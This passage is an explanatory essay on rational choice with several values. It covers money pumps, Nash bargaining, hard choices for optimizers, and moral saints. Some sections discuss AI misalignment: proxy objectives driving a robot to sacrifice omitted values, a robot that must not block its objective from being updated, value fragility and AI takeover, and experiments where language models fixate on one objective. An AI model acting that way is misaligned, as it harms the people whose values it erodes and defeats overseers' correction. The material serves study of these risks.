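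A defender of completeness can object that the rule makes the woman's choices depend on the past. Suppose a second woman has the same preferences but held the orchestra place from the start and never had an offer at £31,000. She may exchange B for A, but the first woman may not, although both face the same two futures. Gustafsson accepts Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what it is rational to do at a given point depends only on what can still happen from there. The first woman's rule violates this principle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that Thornley's and Petersen's work counts against it. Both sides can find some support in ordinary life, since people often keep to a plan because they made it, but also keep putting money into failing projects because they can't forget what they have already given up.

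A more practical difficulty is that the rule requires foresight. Suppose she takes the orchestra place and the orchestra unexpectedly goes bankrupt. The teaching job at £30,000 is still open, and her only other option is unemployment. Applied literally, the rule forbids her to take the job because she once turned down a better version of it. She should obviously take it, so the rule needs an exception for surprises. A trader might then try to exploit the exception by arranging surprises, though a person with complete preferences can also lose money to a better-informed trader.

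Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed if the aim is to predict behaviour. He doesn't develop the point, but for that purpose he defines preferences as dispositions to choose. Once the woman has turned down the £31,000 job, she will keep the orchestra place whenever someone offers her £30,000 to teach, so an observer might reasonably say that she prefers the orchestra. If her refusals keep ruling out options in this way, her behaviour could become harder to distinguish from that of someone with complete preferences.

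Bales also questions how much it matters to be exploitable in this way. He is writing about whether advanced AI systems will come to satisfy the axioms, but most of his reasoning applies to people too. A money pump costs nothing unless somebody knows about the gap, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. People usually exploit others by lying, threatening them or knowing more about the stock market, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against any of this. Making all one's preferences consistent also takes effort that could go into learning about the stock market.

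Bales notes that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can give them circular preferences. On a three-person board, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Companies with such boards survive in ruthless markets, presumably because nobody exploits these preferences or because the benefits of voting outweigh the losses. He concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits, though the risk of exploitation may still lead an agent to make its preferences somewhat more consistent.

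He adds that nobody has produced a money pump for continuity. The closest argument shows that someone who violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of a disaster. The woman who puts lives before music would do this, but a penny spent on a tiny reduction in risk is not a guaranteed loss.

The money pump gives the woman with two job offers a reason to plan ahead, and perhaps to remember what she has turned down. It doesn't show that she must have a preference between teaching and the orchestra, unless we already accept that her past choices should not affect her present ones.

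### Bargaining among values

A person who wants a definite answer might try to combine her values without measuring them on one scale by treating them as parties to a negotiation. A majority vote among them wouldn't reliably give her an answer, because three values could produce the same circle as Alice, Bob and Carol.

Suppose she divides her time between music and volunteering. She gives music a share p and volunteering the remaining 1 − p, and each value does as well as the time it gets. She wants to give music a weight of 0.6 and volunteering 0.4. The weighted sum is

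0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

which is highest at p = 1, so volunteering gets nothing. The result also depends on the units. If she multiplies all the volunteering scores by ten and leaves the weights alone, the sum becomes 0.6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3.4p, and music gets nothing. If there is no correct exchange rate between the two values, there is nothing to tell her which units to use.

Now suppose she multiplies the scores, using the weights as powers:

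p^0.6 × (1 − p)^0.4

To find the best p, she can take the logarithm of the product, 0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p), and set its derivative to zero. This gives 0.6/p = 0.4/(1 − p), so p = 0.6, which means she spends 60% of her time on music and 40% on volunteering. If she multiplies the volunteering scores by ten, the product grows by a factor of 10^0.4, about 2.5, for every p, so the best p is still 0.6.

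The product comes from the mathematician John Nash, who used it in 1950 to say what two people should agree on when they bargain. As London and Mohseni set out his result, each person has a utility at the disagreement point, meaning what they get if the talks fail, and the solution maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

where u is a person's utility from the agreement and d is their utility without one. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. Nobody can do better without making the other do worse. People in identical positions get identical results. Removing options that they would not have chosen makes no difference. And changing the zero point or unit of either person's utility makes no difference. With unequal weights, as in the example, the second condition no longer holds in its simple form.

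Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, built on this idea in a 2022 series of essays on what he calls geometric rationality, after the geometric mean, which multiplies quantities instead of adding them as the ordinary mean does.

When outcomes are certain, none of this conflicts with expected utility theory. The logarithm of the product is a weighted sum of two terms with diminishing returns, like the function used to divide 50 free hours among friends, music, learning and volunteering. An expected utility maximizer could use the product as her utility function. The conflict begins if she evaluates a gamble by taking the product of the values' expected scores. Suppose she can't divide her time and must choose between all music and all volunteering. Each option has a product of 0, but a coin toss between them gives both values an expected score of 0.5, and so a product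 of 0.5. Like someone who ranks policies by their lowest expected score, she prefers the coin toss to either of its possible results, which violates Independence. The best lottery by this rule gives music a 60% chance.

If the coin comes up music, she faces a life with a product of 0, and tossing again would raise it back to 0.5. She will want to toss again every time, unless she treats the first toss as a fair deal that binds her. If she does, her choice depends on what happened earlier, as it did for the woman who turned down £31,000. The theorem that an overall utility function must be a weighted sum of the separate ones doesn't apply to her, because it assumes that the overall ranking satisfies Independence, and hers does not.

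Garrabrant regards such cases as a reason to doubt Independence. Tossing a coin seems a fair way for two people to settle where to live, and each might reasonably prefer it to giving in. It is less clear that one person's values can have a claim to fair treatment, since values, unlike people, have no feelings about losing. If someone choosing between music and volunteering cares only about how much of each her life contains, and not about giving each a chance, she gains nothing from a coin toss that she wouldn't get by choosing.

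The product rule also needs a baseline for each value. Suppose she thinks that music counts for nothing until it has a fifth of her time. She would then maximize (p − 0.2)^0.6 × (1 − p)^0.4, and the best p would rise from 0.6 to 0.68. Two people who bargain have a natural baseline, which is what each would get without a deal. A person weighing her own values has no such baseline, so she has to decide where zero is. That may be easier than finding an exchange rate between music and volunteering, but it is the same sort of judgement.

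The rule also cannot represent the student's predicament. It gives every option a number, so it ranks every pair, and if he were exactly indifferent between two compromises, the smallest improvement to one would make him prefer it. The rule does not put the values on a common scale, but it still does not allow the options to be incommensurable.

### Whether an optimizer can recognize a hard choice

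Wang argues that today's AI agents have a related problem, because they are built to find the best option. Designers who want such an agent to pursue several objectives usually choose between two methods, one of which is to combine the objectives into a single weighted score. An automated car, for example, may choose its path by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Given any two paths, either one scores better or they score the same, so no choice can be hard for the system.

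The other method, called Pareto optimization, is to list the options that no alternative beats on every objective. Bertsimas and colleagues used it to study rules for distributing donated livers in the United States. They simulated hundreds of rules and recorded the deaths, the distance each organ travelled and the differences in access between regions. They discarded the rules that did worse than another on every measure and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Such a list includes easy choices as well as hard ones. If an agent can either prevent the Holocaust or have a piece of cake, both options are on the list, because each is better on one objective. Both bundles of fruit would also be on the list, whether the shopper is indifferent between them or can't compare them.

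Wang calls this the Identification Problem. It means that an AI system may settle questions that the people it acts for regard as open, without telling them. It also complicates the common practice of training systems on records of human choices. If someone goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona, she may have already preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after thinking about what she wanted. The record of her choice is the same in all three cases.

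Wang's suggested solution resembles the student's pair of utility functions. An agent would contain many scoring rules with slightly different weights, each representing a permissible way to balance the objectives, and would act only when all of them agreed. If every rule scored two options equally, the agent would be indifferent. If the rules conflicted, it would register a hard choice, and a small improvement to one option wouldn't end the conflict. Wang hasn't tested whether this is practical. But if it works, the difficulty lies in maximizing a single function, and a system can avoid it by calculating expected utilities on many functions. Someone would still have to choose the range of weights. In the student's case, a score of 15 makes joining better than staying but a score of 14.9 does not, and it is hard to believe that his real uncertainty has such a sharp cutoff.

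An agent that recognizes a hard choice still has to settle it. It can hand the decision to a person or pick at random. Wang thinks a random pick is fine for Lisbon and Barcelona, but it seems wrong for the student. He could instead deliberate until he comes to prefer one option, without learning any new facts. Wang calls this resolving the choice and agrees with Chang that people can do it. Wang argues that AI agents face a Resolution Problem because they can't revise their own objectives as people do. Some systems can modify their reward functions, but only within learning procedures that humans designed for human purposes. Wang takes this limit as a fact about present technology and doesn't claim to prove it. Wang also doesn't recommend removing it, because a system that could revise its objectives might do so in ways its designers would regret.

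It isn't obvious that people resolve hard choices in this sense either. In the two-function model, the student resolves his choice by discarding one function. If he had a good reason to discard 0.4w + 0.6m, then it was never a permissible way to balance his values, and he was ignorant rather than torn. If he had no reason, he seems to have merely picked. Chang answers that a person can create a reason by making a commitment, so a student who commits to the Free French then has more reason to join than he had before. However he resolves the choice, he ends up with a single utility function, 0.6w + 0.4m, which still gives weight to his mother.

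### Looking for a better option

Sometimes a person can re-examine the options without changing the weights. London and Mohseni illustrate this with an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. Their interests seem opposed until they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. "Divide the orange" covers several options, and one of them, separating the seeds from the rind, gives both people what they want.

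Their model of a single person works the same way. Suppose she values an option at 10 and then notices two ways to carry it out. She expects the two versions to average 10, but she might discover that one is worth 12 and the other 8, and then choose the better one. If she thinks the versions might differ in value and comparing them takes little time or effort, she can expect to gain from the comparison. London and Mohseni conclude that a rational person should refine her options and values first and maximize afterwards.

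For a dilemma like the student's, London and Mohseni start with two options, one better for the first value and the other better for the second. The person then divides one option into more specific versions. If she gives some probability to a range of results in which one version is best for both values, she has a chance of finding that version, and she can choose it without deciding how to weigh the values. London and Mohseni call this condition mild and admit that success is not guaranteed. The theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because its premise is that a solution might exist and its conclusion is that the person might find it, with no estimate of how likely that is.

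The student would find this condition hard to meet, because he would need a way of fighting that is at least as good for his mother as staying and at least as good for the war as any other way of fighting. But he may not need to meet it. Suppose he could work for the Resistance in his own town, with a score of 7 for the war and 7 for his mother. This is worse for the war than leaving and worse for his mother than staying at home full time. Yet it scores 7 on both of his utility functions, while joining and staying never score more than 6 on either, so he should choose it. An option has to be best for every value only if every weighting is permissible. If the student is sure that the war deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight, a good enough compromise resolves the dilemma, even if he never finds out which weight is right.

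## What happens to values the objective leaves out

Both of the student's utility functions counted his mother. Suppose he had asked an adviser who knew about the war but not about her. If one way of fighting scored 11 for the war and 0 for his mother, and another scored 10.9 and 10, the adviser would recommend the first. The student would give up everything he could do for his mother to gain a tenth of a point for the war. The adviser has nothing against her, but a maximizer will give up whatever its objective omits for any gain in what the objective counts.

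Omitting a value neglects it more completely than counting it but giving it no resources, because an omitted value can't affect the choice even if circumstances change. The donor who gave everything to the malaria charity would have switched to literacy if literacy had done more good per dollar. The adviser's objective left out the student's mother, so the adviser would give the same recommendation however much more the student could do for her.

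### Everything except boredom

In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky argued that human value is "fragile", meaning that losing a single part of it could leave the future worth almost nothing. He imagined a mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition. It would find the best experience it could and replay it until the end of time. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith lists two more of Yudkowsky's examples. In one, people have wonderful experiences inside machines but no contact with reality. In the other, civilization flourishes but nobody is conscious.

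An intelligent agent would not necessarily develop boredom just because boredom is useful. Any effective agent has a reason to explore while it might still find something better. But if it doesn't value novelty for its own sake, it will stop exploring once further search is unlikely to be worthwhile. Boredom makes the thousandth repetition of an experience add less value than the first. Without boredom, every repetition adds the same value, so the agent spends all its remaining time on the best experience it has found.

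Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes a whole dimension of value, so they don't show that every small error would be as bad. Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith quotes, points out that we could call human faces fragile on the same grounds, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet machine learning systems that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. We would need evidence to know whether a system that learned human values from examples would leave out boredom.

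### A theorem about incomplete objectives

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about omitted values. In their model, a person's utility depends on L attributes of the world and rises with each of them. She can change the world only through a robot, and the objective she gives it is a proxy for her utility function. The proxy counts fewer than L of the attributes and rises with each one it counts.

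The attributes depend on shared, limited resources. A state of the world s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that increases with every attribute. When C(s) = 0, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest attainable value, or raises it without limit if there is no highest value.

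If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Reaching the floor need not be a disaster, since the floor might be comfortable. But if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot may eventually push the person's utility to or below any given level, however low. By the main theorem, this happens for every incomplete proxy if and only if, for each level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns help to produce this condition, because large amounts of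 the goods the proxy counts then can't make up for the loss of the others.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure, the site ends up with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. In their simulation, utility rose at first and then fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy counted.

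### A schedule that leaves out friends

Suppose a woman has 30 free hours a week, and her utility is ln f + ln m + ln l, where f, m and l are her hours with friends, on music and on learning. She spends 22 hours with friends and 4 each on music and learning. She asks a scheduling program to improve her week but tells it only about music and learning, so it maximizes ln m + ln l. The table shows what happens as the program moves hours away from her friends.

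| Friends | Music | Learning | Program's score | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 5.86 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 5.28 | 5.97 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 5.35 | 5.35 |
| 0.2 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 5.40 | 3.79 |

At first the program helps her, because she had too little music and learning. Her utility peaks at ten hours each. The program's score keeps rising after that, with no sign that her utility has started to fall. In the last step, the score rises by 0.05 and her utility falls by about 1.6. As her time with friends approaches zero, her utility falls without limit. If we measure each good by the logarithm of its hours, her case meets all the conditions of the theorem.

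The size of the loss depends on how bad it is to have none of the omitted good, and an incomplete objective leads to disaster only when she can't do without that good. If her utility were √f + √m + √l, a week with no friends would still be worth 7.75, compared with 9.49 for the best week. If she had started with 28 hours for friends and one for each of the others, worth 7.29, the program would have left her better off even after cutting her time with friends to zero.

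The harm also requires the goods to compete for her time. If she saw her friends only at meals, and the program had no control over meals, it could not take that time away. If practising with friends improved her music, the program would keep some hours with them for that purpose. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that every attribute uses up shared resources. This assumption is reasonable for a very powerful optimizer, which could probably find a use for her mealtimes too, but less reasonable for a scheduling program.

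### Limiting the optimizer or updating the objective

The woman could have avoided all the harm by stopping the program at ten hours each. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that designers of advanced AI can't do the same because the turning point is impossible to locate in advance. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it.) The paper also argues that, under strong optimization, the developer's utility plausibly falls by default, perhaps without bound. It therefore calls for a limit on how far anyone optimizes general-purpose AI. The schedule supports the claim about the turning point, but whether the fall has a bound depends on the utility function, as the square roots show.

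Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016. It picks an action from some top fraction of the options, such as the top few per cent, instead of the best one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists it among several proposals for limiting an AI's power to optimize. Suppose the scheduling program considers every way of dividing the 30 hours and picks at random from the highest-scoring tenth. The woman would get at most 4.4 hours with her friends, and about 1.75 on average. That is much better than nothing, but far below the ten hours she would choose.

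Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider regular updates to the objective. At each update, the person should include the attributes where a little more of the shared resource would add the most utility. For the woman, these are initially music and learning, where another hour adds utility at a rate of 1/4, compared with 1/22 for friends. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a gain in such a proxy is also a gain in true utility, as long as the world stays close enough to its state at the last update. The robot must therefore work slowly compared with the time between updates, and it must not prevent the person from updating the objective.

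The robot must also waste nothing. A wasteful robot might destroy a great deal of something its objective omits in exchange for a tiny gain in something it includes. In the worst case, the only way the person can guarantee that she loses nothing is to switch the robot off immediately.

Another remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything the proxy omits. If the proxy is also updated, this can lead to the best outcome. Suppose the woman fixes music at 4 hours and tells the program about friends and learning, which get 13 hours each. She then fixes learning at 13 and tells it about friends and music, which get 8.5 hours each. If she keeps pairing the good she has most of with the one she has least of, the week converges on ten hours each. But she can do this only because she knows all three of her values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to keep a robot from changing a large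 and unknown set of things.

### When the objective is only slightly wrong

An objective can include everything people value and still go wrong. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) discusses when maximizing a proxy is harmful and suggests that this is a problem for applying decision theory at all. Anyone who writes down a utility function to use it, like the couple choosing a honeymoon, is probably working with a proxy. The couple are fairly safe because they compare only three holidays. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) write in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that Neth also criticized the 2021 model for considering only proxies that omit attributes. Other proxies might include every attribute but combine them too simply.

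Cross and colleagues study proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that maximizing such a proxy can lead to any state where nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant using a proxy that counts both meals served and customer satisfaction. For some such proxies, the best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Including every attribute prevents pure waste but doesn't guarantee a balance between them.

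Cross and colleagues also show that a proxy can be right almost everywhere and still be disastrous. Suppose an AI controls two switches at a railway junction. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. If the AI rates the crash 1 but agrees with people about the other three settings, it chooses the crash. In a continuous world, a catastrophic proxy exists no matter how small a proportion of states the designers allow it to be wrong about. They stress that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one, and they describe the proxy in their proof as "not particularly natural".

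A proxy with small errors everywhere is much less dangerous. Suppose f is the true utility function, g is the proxy, and they never differ by more than ε on any outcome. Let x be the best outcome according to f and y the best according to g. Then

f(y) ≥ g(y) − ε ≥ g(x) − ε ≥ f(x) − 2ε

so maximizing the proxy costs at most 2ε. Fragility therefore requires a large error about at least one outcome that the optimizer can reach. At the junction, the error about the crash was as large as it could be.

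### Other people's values

In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), Carlsmith defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. In *An even deeper atheism*, he asks whether this claim applies between humans. The answer affects how much people should fear each other's values. AI safety writers often use the example of a paperclip maximizer, an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, most people might be paperclip maximizers from one another's point of view.

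Carlsmith observes that some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, or with happiness in a machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, their values would ruin the future. Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a route through the city and then end up far apart. Utilitarians, religious believers and libertarians all agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, partly because people developed all these views by thinking about the same everyday cases, but with unlimited power they would build very different worlds. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would fill the universe with bliss. Negative utilitarians, who want only to prevent suffering, have much in common with them but might prefer an empty universe.

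Taken to its limit, the argument would lead a person to trust nobody else with great power, not even her own future self, since reading a book might change her values slightly. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion. He thinks that many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, and that the argument needs a much fuller account of when two sets of values diverge. The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed that optimizers often push the variables missing from their objective to extremes, but Carlsmith finds this observation inadequate because two people whose values differ slightly may not have left anything out.

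If people differ only in how they weigh the same goods, the loss can be small. Suppose someone else planned the week of the woman with 50 free hours, and moved a tenth of the total weight from friends to volunteering. She would spend 15 hours with friends instead of 20, and 10 volunteering instead of 5. By her own utility function, that is about as bad as losing two and a quarter of her 50 hours. The loss can be much larger when the objective leaves a value out. The two kinds of utilitarian agree that suffering is bad, but the negative utilitarian gives happiness no positive value, and under strong optimization this omission leads to an empty universe.

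Carlsmith suggests that much of the danger comes from imagining a single agent with power over everything. People with different values already live together, partly because nobody can impose their perfect world on everyone else. One reader commented on the essay that if every powerful agent with different values made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, which seems wrong. But Carlsmith doesn't think dividing power solves the problem. A world shared among several AIs that each want a different kind of office supply might have no place for people, so those who care about good things would still need enough power to protect those things.

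### Language models with several objectives

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems balance several stated objectives. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, four simple text-based tasks. The models ran each task ten times, for 100 steps per run, and received a reward after every step.

- In the sustainability task, the model harvested a resource that grew back.
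- In single-objective homeostasis, it kept one quantity close to a target despite random changes. Too much was as bad as too little.
- In multi-objective homeostasis, it did the same for two independent quantities.
- In the balancing task, it divided a limited harvest between two goods with diminishing returns.

Both models mostly succeeded with a single target. In the sustainability task, one harvested too much and the other too little. The most serious failures came in the tasks with two objectives, often after the model had been playing well. In one balancing run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with fairly even harvests, but from the eleventh step on it put all ten units into the first good. It finished with 1,076 of that good and 154 of the other. A hint about the need for balance helped considerably, though GPT-4o mini made the same mistake in at least one run with the hint.

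In one homeostasis run, GPT-4o mini's requests for the second quantity rose from 15 units to 20, then 25, and eventually 325, leaving that quantity 10,978 units above its target. The first quantity ended only 3 units from its target, so the model had not abandoned it. *BioBlue* says that the models neglected the other objective in this task, but *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, says only that they sometimes did.

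Neither account gives failure rates. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averages would hide the pattern, because failures begin at different steps and different runs favour different objectives. That justifies not relying on average scores, but they could still have reported how many of the ten runs failed. The research was mostly done at a hackathon in early 2025, and nobody seems to have replicated it with newer models, so we can't tell how common the problem is today.

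It is also doubtful that these failures came from maximizing anything. The rewards fell when a quantity overshot its target, and they had diminishing returns in the balancing task, so a model that maximized them would have kept both objectives in balance. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations they didn't test. The models might copy their own recent actions, drift into erratic behaviour in long repetitive tasks, or fall back on maximizing without limit. Or their training might have added objectives together without diminishing returns, which would make it reasonable for the models to concentrate on one.

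Studies of related tasks give some support to the idea that the models were repeating themselves. Schmied and colleagues (2025) found that language models tend to favour actions that appear often in their recent history, and that reinforcement learning improved their decisions. This is some evidence against blaming reinforcement learning for the failures, although the experiments used simple gambling problems and noughts and crosses, not competing objectives. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which models run a simulated vending machine business, every model had some runs that went badly wrong, even the models that usually made a profit. Some models forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, which suggests that models can fail at long tasks even when they have only one goal.

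## People who live for one goal

A person can lose most of what she values by deciding that one thing matters more than everything else and arranging her life around it, even if nobody gave her a faulty objective. Philosophers have mostly discussed the case where that one thing is morality, perhaps because morality is the hardest goal to refuse.

### Moral saints

Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, imagines someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are like that. Someone who spends all his time feeding the hungry, healing the sick or raising money for Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. A good life doesn't require any particular one of these, but Wolf thinks a life with nothing of the kind is strangely barren.

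So far this is a corner solution, with time as the budget. Wolf thinks the moral saint's case is worse, because the desire to be as good as possible has authority over other desires and "subsumes or demotes" them. A woman who gives up nearly everything to swim in the Olympics only has one desire that is stronger than her others. Wolf describes two kinds of saint. The Loving Saint's values have themselves collapsed, since he finds his happiness in other people's and gives up his fishing trip or his stereo so gladly that we wonder whether he ever loved them. The Rational Saint still wants these things but no longer pursues them.

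A saint can by luck have other interests, such as a good golf game that helps him secure a large donation, but he can't encourage them for their own sake. Wolf doubts that any argument could justify making an elaborate duck pâté when the labour could be put to other uses. People who enjoy fine cooking have to decide not to justify every activity against its alternatives, and a saint will never make that decision.

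Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replies that real saints are nothing like this. St Francis was eccentric, Gandhi and Jesus offended people by being very truthful instead of very nice, and saints tend to have an exceptional capacity for joy. This is a good answer to Wolf's worry that a saint would be bland, but a weaker one to her worry about time, since a joyful saint may still have no time to play the oboe. If real saints do make time for other interests, that may be because they don't meet Wolf's definition, which requires every action to be the best one possible.

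Wolf also considers a utilitarian who allows himself some hobbies because they make him more useful. She accepts that this could make sense, but thinks the hobbies would get very little time, since the sick and the starving have so much more to gain. He would also have to keep checking that the hobbies were still worthwhile, and she doubts that anyone can be passionate about something while doing that. If he grows roses, his enjoyment is part of the general happiness, so the roses aren't merely a means to it. But he values them only as a contribution to that total and would give them up for any pastime that contributed slightly more, while someone who loves roses for their beauty and delicacy might not.

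This objection is strong against a utility function that contains only happiness. If the function has a separate term for beauty, the gardener can also refuse the exchange, unless the gain in happiness is large enough to outweigh the loss. Wolf rejects the assumption that it is always better to be morally better, though she doesn't conclude that utilitarianism is false. She argues that we can also ask what kinds of life are good for a person to lead, and she doubts that any theory can tell us how to weigh that question against morality. Even if she is right, someone who settles such conflicts consistently still has preferences that a utility function can represent.

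### Integrity and one thought too many

The philosopher Bernard Williams made a related objection with two examples in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. In the first, George, a chemist who badly needs work to support his family, could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. In the second, Jim, a traveller in South America, comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty innocent people. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one himself.

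A utilitarian will probably tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Williams objects to how the theory reaches these answers, whether or not they are correct. It makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so George's decision depends on the other chemist's plans and Jim's on the captain's. The theory counts George's opposition to weapons as one possible source of satisfaction among everyone's, and he should put it aside if doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. Williams thinks this is reasonable for many projects, such as ordinary tastes, but not for a commitment that has shaped a person's life. In his view, requiring George to put such a commitment aside cuts him off from his own convictions and makes him a channel between other people's projects and the best overall result.

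Williams also argues that maximizing satisfaction could not be everyone's only goal. Unless people first wanted other things, such as food, a career, the success of a cause or one another's company, there would be nothing to satisfy. He adds that people become happy by being involved in something other than the pursuit of happiness. So a utilitarian needs other people to have varied goals. But any one utilitarian might still spend his whole life satisfying their goals instead of his own.

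In Williams's best-known example, a man can save only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, Williams says the wife might hope her husband's motivating thought would simply be that she was his wife. If he also thought that people in such situations are allowed to save their wives, he would have had "one thought too many". A Kantian who looks for a general principle has the same problem as a utilitarian. For Williams, her place in her husband's life justifies the rescue.

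These objections are a problem for people whose utility functions are impartial, as those of many consequentialists are, but not for expected utility theory itself. Utilitarianism requires George to count everyone's satisfactions equally, while expected utility theory leaves the weights up to him. If he counts who makes the weapons as part of the outcome, and it matters enough to him that he doesn't make them himself, refusing the job maximizes his expected utility. The husband can likewise give his wife's life more weight than a stranger's. He doesn't need a second thought, since he can meet the theory's standard without calculating.

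### Maximizing without always calculating

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) tries to defend even the impartial maximizer. He begins with John, a model husband to Anne. When a friend admires his devotion, John explains that people should help others when they are especially well placed to, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone. Everything he says is kind, but Anne might be hurt to hear it, because neither she nor their marriage seems to matter to him except as an opportunity to do good.

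To see whether John has to think this way, Railton turns to the "paradox of hedonism". A man who pursues only his own happiness may end up less happy than people who care about their friends and their work for their own sake. Railton compares him to a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. When a coach advises him to concentrate on the game itself, the player gradually becomes absorbed in it, enjoys it more and wins more often. He still knows he wants to win, and he would have dropped the new approach if it had made him play worse, but on court he no longer tells himself that winning is all he cares about.

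The same distinction applies to morality. A subjective consequentialist tries to work out which action would do the most good whenever he has a choice. A sophisticated consequentialist wants to lead the life that does the most good and uses whatever ways of thinking lead to it. These often don't include calculation. Someone who stops to calculate in an emergency may be too late, a timid employee who deliberates about asking for a raise will talk himself out of it, and a tightrope walker who reflects on the value of concentrating may lose his concentration. A person can also learn the habit of giving more time to important decisions without working out the ideal amount, so he doesn't have to deliberate about how long to deliberate.

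In the LessWrong essay *On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics*, the writer recalls never being able to answer when friends asked about terminal goals, and finding it more natural to try to be loyal or brave. The essay presents this as a way to make decisions when a person is too tired or rushed to trace all the consequences. A commenter who believes in consequentialism replied that "virtue ethics is what works".

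Railton's improved version of John is Juan, who says that he helps his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When a friend asks about the needier people he could help, Juan answers that close relationships are among the best things in life, that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was neediest, and that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out. He doesn't usually act for the sake of the general good, but he would try to live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible. Railton calls this a counterfactual condition on his motives.

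Juan's devotion can even lead him to do something he knows is not for the best. He and Linda live apart and normally meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip, although the fare would have done more good if he had sent it to Oxfam to dig a well. Railton says that the trip was wrong, but that Juan may still have the right character. If he were the sort of man who would have sent the money instead, he would be less devoted to Linda, and might become so cynical and self-centred that he did less good overall.

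For example, suppose that Juan's devotion to Linda does 20 units of good a year by sustaining his marriage and his will to help others. It also leads him to make three extra trips, each of which does 4 units less good than a gift to Oxfam. The trips reduce the total by only 12 units, so he should stay devoted, even though he would do more good on each occasion by not going. He can't get the 20 units without the trips, because he wouldn't be devoted to Linda if he skipped a trip whenever a gift would do slightly more good.

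### Whether Juan's marriage is only a means

This defence depends on the numbers in the calculation. If each trip did 7 units less good than the gift, the total loss from the three would be 21 units, and Juan should try to become less devoted. That could happen without any change in his marriage if a charity found a cheaper way to dig wells. Wolf thinks the defence usually fails for people like Juan, because the extra happiness that he and those around him get from a fuller life is tiny compared with what he could do for the poor. Railton replies that how much people are morally required to do depends partly on how others behave and what institutions exist. For instance, if a country has good public disaster relief, untrained volunteers would probably get in the way. He also thinks people can't bring about such institutions if they have abandoned everything that matters to them. Neither offers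 measurements, and the answer probably differs a great deal between people.

Juan might leave Linda under some conditions, but that doesn't make her only a means. Railton points out that if valuing something for its own sake meant never letting anything override it, a man could not value both his wife and his child that way, since he might have to choose between them. A commitment is terminal if it gives a person reasons directly, regardless of its strength. This distinction is useful well beyond Railton's theory. Anyone with several terminal values will sometimes sacrifice one for another, and doing so doesn't show that the sacrificed value was instrumental.

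Cocking and Oakley (1995) think that Railton is wrong to locate the problem in a consequentialist's motives, because it comes from the disposition that governs them. On their view, kinds of relationship differ partly in the conditions under which a person would end them. A consequentialist's friendships depend on their contribution to the overall good, even if he never thinks about that contribution, so changing his motives doesn't help.

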